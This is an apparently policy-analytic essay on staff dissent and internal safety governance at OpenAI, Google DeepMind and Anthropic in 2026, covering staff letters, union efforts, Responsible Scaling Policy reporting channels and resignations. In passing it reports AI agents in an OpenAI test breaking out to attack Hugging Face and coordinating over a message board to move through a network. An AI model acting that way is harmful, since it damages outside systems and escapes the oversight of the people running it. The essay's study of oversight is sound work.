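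In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, Sabin reported. On the day OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general said he was asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. A request to preserve documents probably affects internal arguments more than a speech does, because executives who reject a warning in writing know that an investigator may read their answer.

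OpenAI was also preparing for an expected stock market listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The listing gave leadership reason both to keep releasing models and to fear another public failure.

The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had better evidence than the two employees because they could show that the model was worse than its predecessor on measures OpenAI already used to judge whether a model was ready. By then OpenAI also required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. For GPT-6 Astra it had introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The two employees were pointing to missing monitoring, which cannot produce a failed test, and they had no company rule to cite that required monitoring of every test.

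The published accounts of Jain's interview give no scores or pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether leadership would apply the same bar to a more valuable product. Jain also said that OpenAI set a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so a dangerous internal test might not have met the same resistance.

Two decisions at one company aren't enough to tell which change mattered most. The breach seems to have mattered a great deal, since OpenAI linked its new safeguards to it. The test results best explain why leadership stopped this model while continuing to develop others. Publicity about the ignored emails cannot have been a cause, because the Times reported on them after OpenAI announced its decision.

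### What the Safety Advisory Group can stop

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, might seem the natural place for a dispute about testing. It oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling the most severe risks of its models. The group reviews a model's abilities and safeguards, and can recommend approving a release, doing more tests or adding protections.

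But the group only advises, so it cannot stop a release or a test if leadership disagrees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can "approve or reject these recommendations", with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also leaves final decisions to leadership. The group's advice can still influence executives, who would find it awkward to explain rejecting a written recommendation if the model later caused harm.

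The framework also covered tests less thoroughly than releases. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so the requirement for safeguards during development probably did not yet apply to the models that worried the two employees. No public account shows whether their warning reached the group.

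The group also depends on other staff for its evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of these rules, gave a separate Preparedness team the job of studying risks and sending the group regular reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, the group may have lost one of its main sources of independent analysis in the month of the breach.

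OpenAI has since tightened its process but has not clearly strengthened the Safety Advisory Group. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It said these decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, which does not guarantee that the group will see each one. On-call staff now have more direct power over a test than the group does, because they can end an experiment that triggers a serious alert.

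Draft guidelines published on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could go further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines allow for dissent and call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three must agree, the head of safety could block a training run without waiting for a breach. However, OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and leadership could presumably replace a head of safety who refused too often.

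In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be making it. Safety staff have reason for a similar concern, because leadership could decide differently next time.

### Can executives act on every warning?

Executives at a large AI company hear many warnings, and most do not come true. Suppose they receive 60 a year and that investigating each one delays testing by two working days. If the delays don't overlap, acting on every warning would delay testing by 120 working days, nearly half the working year. Hindsight also makes some warnings look more convincing than they did at the time. The two emails became news because a breach followed, while nobody reports on warnings that came to nothing. When the executives read the emails, they may have had no incident to weigh against the delay.

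This is a fair defence of executives who compare warnings and act on the most serious. It works less well for the answer the employees say they received, that the tests must finish on time, because that answer could be used to reject any warning, however serious. Replying that the danger was small, or that another safeguard covered it, would have shown that the executives had considered the warning. The full emails might show that they weighed the risk, but the published account mentions only the schedule.

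The employees were also asking for monitoring, which would let the company check many worries at once without stopping work for each one. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Before July, leadership could reasonably have asked for evidence that monitoring was worth the extra computing power, or tried it first on the riskiest tests. ExploitGym would have been an obvious candidate, since it involved instructing models with reduced safeguards to break into computer systems.

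Executives could handle many warnings by having someone not responsible for the launch date sort them, and by giving written reasons for rejecting any that describe severe harm. The US nuclear regulator's procedure requires written reasons, though an AI company would need them in days rather than months. Written reasons would also have helped in June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. A week later, the leaders handling the next incident could have read that agents were using a message board to move through the network, and asked whether it was safe to restart.

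## Staff letters and the bargaining power of researchers

OpenAI's executives could put off two worried employees with an email about the schedule, but a thousand employees are harder to put off. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Whether a letter like this can change leadership's decisions depends on what the signatories ask for and whether they could withhold something the company needs.

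### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted

They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need to buy time, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

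A copy of the list from the day of publication, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang, a signatory and OpenAI safety researcher whom the company dismissed in October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* counts 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

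In a post quoted by thezvi, Wang guessed that the signatories were about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier labs. With 1,386 signatories, that would mean the labs employ between about 13,900 and 17,300 people. Wang's guess looks high for the workforce as a whole. On the day of publication, Andrew Trask compared the names on the website with LinkedIn's staff numbers, and his figures appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

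| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Even if all 1,386 signatories had worked at these three companies, they would have made up just over 5 percent of the staff. Wang may have meant only researchers and engineers, while LinkedIn's count also includes salespeople and recruiters.

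### A letter the employers endorsed

It is hard to see the petition as staff defying their leaders, because some of those leaders signed it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

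The letter also didn't require anyone to give anything up. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the people who signed did not want a pause. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants AI development stopped, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger. The letter needed mild wording to attract so many signatures. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but that a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

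People often suspect that companies support such letters to get rules that hurt smaller competitors, or to advertise how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. He is probably right about his colleagues, but their sincerity does not explain why their employers endorsed the statement, and a company that agrees it cannot slow down alone also gains an excuse for not slowing down.

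"Pacing the Frontier" was therefore a weak challenge to leadership. It was closer to joint lobbying by companies and staff than to internal dissent, though less so at Google and Meta. When Gold (2026) reported the story in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Meta had declined to comment and Google had not yet responded. Some staff also went further than their employers in personal comments on the website. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

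On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid press attention. But if others feared their employers, they were afraid to agree publicly with a statement that their own executives had signed, and would presumably be more afraid to oppose a product launch.

The statement may matter more for later disputes. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The ten Boeing employees who went public after Joshua Dean's death had not known that others shared their worries. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast now knows that hundreds of colleagues want the option to slow down, and can remind executives that they agreed.

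### Four demands that executives had to answer

Google and OpenAI staff have also opposed specific decisions, all of them about military work.

| Campaign | Demand | Support | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 Google staff | Let the contract lapse and published a pledge on weapons |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI staff | Both signed classified deals with stated limits |
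| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 600 Google staff, later about 1,000 | Google signed |
| Union drive at Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 | End military use by the US and Israel, and let staff refuse projects | 98 percent in a vote of one union's members | Google refused voluntary recognition |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. After the letter and several resignations, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract, which ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This remains the clearest case of AI staff reversing a decision, but Google removed the pledge in February 2025, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. The protest also did not stop Maven itself, which continued without Google. The US military has reportedly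 used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, which had asked for a contract term to keep its models out of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. In a letter quoted by Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, staff at Google and OpenAI called on their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands from the Pentagon. The letter had just over 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had already voiced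 support for Anthropic's position.

OpenAI signed a deal for classified work that same month. Altman said he was confident that the contract would prevent domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. If he is right, the signatories got much of what they wanted, but outsiders cannot check how the military uses a model on a classified network. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy.

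Google staff concluded that promises about classified work were worth little. "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," they wrote to Pichai on 27 April, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed the letter.

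Google made the deal anyway, and its agreement allows "any lawful use". According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the agreement reportedly excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to control or veto what the government does. The signatories had warned about a very similar situation.

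Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had opposed the deal in person. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes having lunch with Dean, messaging the chief executive and proposing a framework that no one evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Turner resigned in June. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October over Google's military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google replied that staff had dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that its policies prohibited retaliation. Turner's account suggests that access to senior people was not enough to change the decision.

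### Why Maven worked and the later letters did not

Google has made it harder for staff to organise since 2018. A person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Project Maven. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The protesters were also fewer. News Ghana reported that about two-fifths of an early count of 560 signatures, or roughly 225, came from the AI division. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reported that an earlier DeepMind letter against military contracts, in May 2024, had about 200 signatures, or 5 percent of the lab. Unless DeepMind has shrunk since then, about 95 percent of its staff did not sign in April 2026 either. Some of them surely agreed with the letter and kept quiet,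 but leadership could reasonably doubt that it faced a mass departure.

Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and keep selling other products to the government. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on limits, and OpenAI had taken the work. This is probably the most important difference from 2018, because it would have influenced Google's executives however many employees had signed.

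### The union drive at DeepMind

A union could give DeepMind's London staff a legal right to negotiate, which a letter does not. The union drive began when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them. The 98 percent vote covered only CWU members at DeepMind, not employees in general (Fortune, 2026). Organisers want Google to end military use of its technology by the US and Israel, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse to work on projects for moral reasons.

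Google declined to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks did not produce recognition, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

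In early December staff were still waiting to vote. A successful ballot would cover about 1,000 people according to WIRED, or 1,200 according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). A recent change in the law has made it easier for unions to recruit. In November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

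Even a recognised union might not be able to bargain over the contracts. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes a Google spokesperson describing the request as one to negotiate "on pay, hours and holiday". Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse a project could arguably count as a working condition, since it concerns what a manager may order an employee to do. Cancelling a Pentagon contract is much harder to classify that way. Google could still choose to discuss it, for instance to retain staff or end bad publicity.

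DeepMind's staff have won a smaller concession. When Liguori and Kirsch resigned, they drew attention to a contract clause that barred researchers in Britain from ever criticising Google. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and by 3 November the company had dropped the lifelong ban for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts. In 2024 OpenAI also made quick concessions on its exit papers while refusing its safety team computing power. Companies seem more willing to change the terms of employment than the decisions their staff object to.

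### When scarce skills give leverage

DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that the company worries a great deal about people leaving and has had no layoffs in years. But a company needs scarce skills only for some tasks, and the disputed task may not be one of them. Google had already trained the Gemini models it offered the Pentagon, so the researchers who built them could withhold work only on the next model.

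Objectors' bargaining power also depends on where they work. If only 40 people could keep a company's training runs going, losing 25 of them would cause far more disruption than losing 600 people scattered across a workforce the size of Google's. Some DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. This would put pressure on the company where it depends on them most. In the passages of the April letter that the press quoted, by contrast, staff appealed to Google's values and reputation and did not threaten to stop work.

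Safety teams are often badly placed to exert this kind of pressure. Google replaced the leaders of its Ethical AI team and OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, and neither change delayed a product.

Layoffs weaken staff threats to leave, because people who expect difficulty finding another job are less likely to quit. Layoffs can also push staff towards acting together. Steinhorn reports growing interest in unions at Meta, Google and Microsoft amid job cuts.

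Scarce skills don't help dissenters when most of their colleagues gain from the decision. Staff who own company shares benefit from a lucrative contract or an early release, which may partly explain why only 3.7 percent of US workers in computing and mathematics belong to unions, compared with about 10 percent in other fields. In 2023, when a share sale was at stake, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Their skills gave them great leverage, which they used against the directors who were supposed to supervise him.

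### What studies of technology workers have found

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He analysed them both as the work of a group of experts with shared beliefs and as bargaining between workers and employers. He credited their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which came from high demand for scarce talent. He did not assume that the culture or the bargaining power would last.

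For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21, across five continents, about ethical concerns they had had at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get them resolved, because their jobs or finances were insecure or because the organisation's incentives discouraged it. The researchers argued that workers need the collective power to fix ethical problems as well as the training to spot them.

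Belfield studied campaigns that were large enough to become public, while Widder and colleagues also heard from people whose objections failed. The respondents in the second study included contractors and staff outside the technology industry, who are easier to replace than a leading AI researcher, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. Neither study measured how often dissent succeeds. Still, Belfield's two conditions fit the later cases fairly well. DeepMind's researchers had scarce skills in 2026, but the April letter did not show that most of them shared a view about military work.

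### If AI does the research

Leadership fears losing researchers because replacing them takes months. If AI systems can do their work, replacing them takes less time, and leadership has less reason to fear a threat to leave. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

Anthropic's figures show how quickly this could happen. The company disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so there is reason for some caution about them, but researchers who count on being irreplaceable in two years are taking a risk.

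An example shows why AI's effect on researchers' leverage is uncertain. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who do equally valuable work, and 20 resign. Without AI, the company loses 20 percent of its research until it replaces them. If AI leads 26 percent of the work and can continue without them, the company loses 20 percent of the remaining 74 percent, or about 15 percent of the total. If AI can also take over some of the 20 researchers' work, the company loses less. But if people must set the AI's goals and check its results before its work can proceed, losing a fifth of those people could still delay a fifth of all the research.

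Automation might therefore give more power, for a while, to the staff who are still needed. If five people supervise the work that fifty used to do, two resignations would hurt the company badly. However, leadership could more easily fill five posts than fifty with people who agree with it, and could more easily keep five people happy with money. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", which is a good argument as long as people do the maintenance.

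Researchers would also still have their inside knowledge. An employee who has read an alarming test result can warn the board or a regulator even if the company no longer needs her work. But if AI systems run the tests and summarise the results, fewer people will see the evidence first-hand and be able to blow the whistle.

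## Anthropic's internal safeguards and its public resignations, 2024–2026

A researcher who objects alone can't threaten a strike, so she needs a procedure that works for one person. Anthropic has written one into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it adopted in 2023 for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company presents itself as one of the more cautious AI developers, so its leadership has at least as much reason as any other AI company's to let staff challenge it.

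### How staff report a suspected breach

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, an employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can file a signed or anonymous report and choose who receives it. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. It also promises to protect the employee from retaliation.

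Every quarter, Anthropic updates the board on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The quarterly update is probably the more useful protection for a dissenter, since an executive who wrongly dismisses a report knows that directors will hear about it. But they might not hear for three months, and a company can finish testing and release a model in less time. Anthropic also does not promise that directors will see the report itself rather than a summary.

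The officer who receives employees' reports also approves decisions to develop or release models and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether Anthropic has assessed a risk adequately. An employee who reports a bad release decision may therefore be complaining to one of the two people who made it.

In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies. Reports about Kaplan's conduct went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the current rules, any report about the officer must go to at least one board member. That member need not be independent, and both Amodeis sit on the board.

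Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 described an anonymous process for notifying the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded these channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach (Anthropic, 2026). The channels are still only partly independent, because staff can bypass the officer but the rules make no special provision for a complaint about the chief executive.

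Anthropic has published very little about how often staff use the process. AIWI wrote that the company had shared some information informally during a review with METR, and urged Anthropic to publish usage and outcomes regularly. The company's public log of policy changes doesn't include the number of reports.

The log describes four lapses from the policy's first year that Anthropic found in reviewing its own compliance. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In another, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months because rushed tests had been worse. Anthropic may well be right, but leadership could respond to an employee's report of a breach in the same way, by relaxing the rule.

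### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's leaders also set up an outside body to supervise them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five members who have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors. At first they could elect one of five, and that number was to rise in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. The board then had seven members, so the Trust had appointed at least four.

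Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it, so leadership has some influence over the choice but does not make the appointments.

| Who might act on a concern | Who chooses them | What they can do | How staff reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Investigate reports; approve or refuse development and release | Directly |
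| Another executive | Anthropic | Receive reports | Directly |
| Board | Shareholders and the Trust | Approve policy changes; dismiss the chief executive | Through quarterly updates, or directly if the report is about the officer |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elect directors; request an outside review; approve some risk assessments | Through written feedback that executives pass on |

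The feedback in the last row concerns Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Staff comment on a draft, and the chief executive and the officer approve the final version. They must then send the report and the staff's comments to the board and the Trust. A safety researcher's written criticism can therefore reach the trustees, but normally only after the executives have decided. The policy does not list the trustees among those who can receive a report of a breach.

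The Trust has something close to a veto in one situation. If Anthropic concludes that a model is dangerous but decides to release it in large part because competitors' models pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis.

In April 2026 the trustees also gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A trustee who had read a worrying comment from staff could use this right to get a second opinion. To do more than that, the Trust would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff and Microsoft sided with him and most of the directors lost their seats.

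Fewer employees can now check the full evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to give the complete version to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the cleared staff get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, and 200 is still a large number of potential critics, though leadership can influence which employees are included.

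### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A researcher who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite that commitment and report a breach. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that did not include the commitment.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or that appear to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

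- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

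Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. After readers pointed out that the February text was unclear, the company added wording in April to state that it remained free to do so.

Anthropic said it made the change because one developer cannot control the total risk. If it stopped to build better safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and make them safer. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

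This argument is strongest if competitors would ignore a pause, but they might take notice, and so might governments. A promise that depends on what competitors do gives them a reason to make the same kind of promise, and then no company has to stop first. On the other hand, a company misleads people if it leaves an unconditional pledge in place while expecting to break it under pressure, and Anthropic was at least open about the change.

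The new version also gave outsiders more information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use the Risk Reports to signal that it considers the industry's risks unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A safety researcher would probably welcome that candour, but could no longer cite an absolute rule against proceeding. The two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring also had no absolute rule to cite.

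Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Consultation does not let the trustees block a change. In its published reasons for dropping the pledge, Anthropic cites competition but does not say what the trustees advised or how staff reacted. Any employee objections have stayed largely out of public view.

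The reporting process would not have helped them, because it covers breaches of the policy, and amending the policy through the proper procedure is not a breach. An employee who thought the amendment dangerous could only argue against it, appeal informally to a director, or leave. The US nuclear regulator's procedure is broader because it lets staff challenge a position the agency has formally adopted, even if nobody has broken a rule.

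### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in the same month as the revision. In a public letter, he wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, and that he had seen this in himself, in the company and in society.

Sharma did not name a decision he opposed. His letter does not link his departure to the dropped pledge, though the two happened close together. He may have been describing the ordinary compromises of working at a fast-growing company, or a particular dispute he felt unable to discuss. He gave up his job and any unvested equity, though the amount is not public.

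His letter gave leadership little to answer. It said that living by one's values is difficult, which is much harder to investigate than, for example, an allegation that executives ignored a test result. No public evidence links any later change at Anthropic to the letter. Colleagues who knew what he had been working on may have understood more from it than outsiders did.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

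Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention, and his accusations were more direct. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He worked on making models more capable, not on finding their dangers. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

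Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but admit their fears in private, according to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, and that people at Anthropic understood them well but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

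That is close to Anthropic's own argument for dropping its pledge. Coxon and the company's leaders largely agree about the danger and the pressure of competition, but they disagree about how to respond. Coxon argued that entering such a race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He was optimistic about coordination, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He thought avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

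In an interview for Mills's *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process". He thought people sometimes used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon would have secured an eighth of his Anthropic equity by staying another two months, if it vested evenly over four years. He argued that he no longer stood to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, which counters the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are advertising. He still held OpenAI equity and could in theory gain from damage to Anthropic, but he had accused OpenAI in the same posts, which makes that motive unlikely.

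*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work but was not speaking for the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Alongside Coxon's charges, Mint quoted an earlier statement by Anthropic that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That statement was not a response to Coxon, and it does not address his main claim, that competition will make such a promise harder to keep.

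Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X within about a day, and he later testified as well. His warning reached far more people than an internal report would have, but in it he did not ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision, so it is hard to tell what would have counted as success.

### Why neither resignation was whistleblowing in the narrow sense

The headline of Mills's article calls Coxon a whistleblower, as people often call anyone who leaves a company and warns the public about it. In the narrower sense, a whistleblower has to disclose specific information, and Sharma's letter contained none. Coxon gave his opinion of a strategy that both companies pursue openly, and he said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners.

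Coxon came closest to a disclosure when he claimed that senior people admit fears in private that they play down in public. The claim is plausible, but he gave no names or documents, so outsiders cannot test it. If he had named an executive and quoted an internal message that contradicted a public statement, regulators or investors could have examined the discrepancy. Testimony can also be whistleblowing if the witness reveals new facts, but Coxon's published September warning did not rely on any new facts.

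Both men objected to the company's whole direction rather than reporting a breach. Their resignations are therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke its policy, and they do not test whether its reporting process works. This is no criticism of either man. Someone who thinks a whole industry is behaving recklessly may have no secret to reveal, because the reckless behaviour is public.

### Why so few disputes at Anthropic become public

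Gebru's dispute with Google and the two employees' emails at OpenAI both became public in some detail. No comparable account has emerged of Anthropic's safety staff fighting a particular decision. One explanation is that the safeguards work and that staff settle disagreements internally. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from raising safety concerns, and not to hide any such clause. Hubinger also agreed publicly that his employer had no plan, which a senior researcher would be unlikely to write at a company that punished critics.

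His reply is weaker evidence about disputes over particular decisions. Anthropic's leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who agrees with such a warning is not contradicting them. It would take more courage to write that a specific model should not have been released last week. Confidentiality agreements would also prevent staff from sharing much of the evidence for such a claim.

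Staff may also have few disputes because they share their leaders' view of the race. People who reject that view can decline to join Anthropic or leave, as Coxon did, so those who stay might raise few objections even if the reporting process were poor.

In 2026, after Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded information about them. His office's follow-up letter listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it that such an incident could happen. The incomplete answer does not imply that a warning existed. If staff had given one and executives had ignored it, the case would resemble OpenAI's. If executives had acted on it but failed to prevent the incidents, Anthropic would look considerably better.

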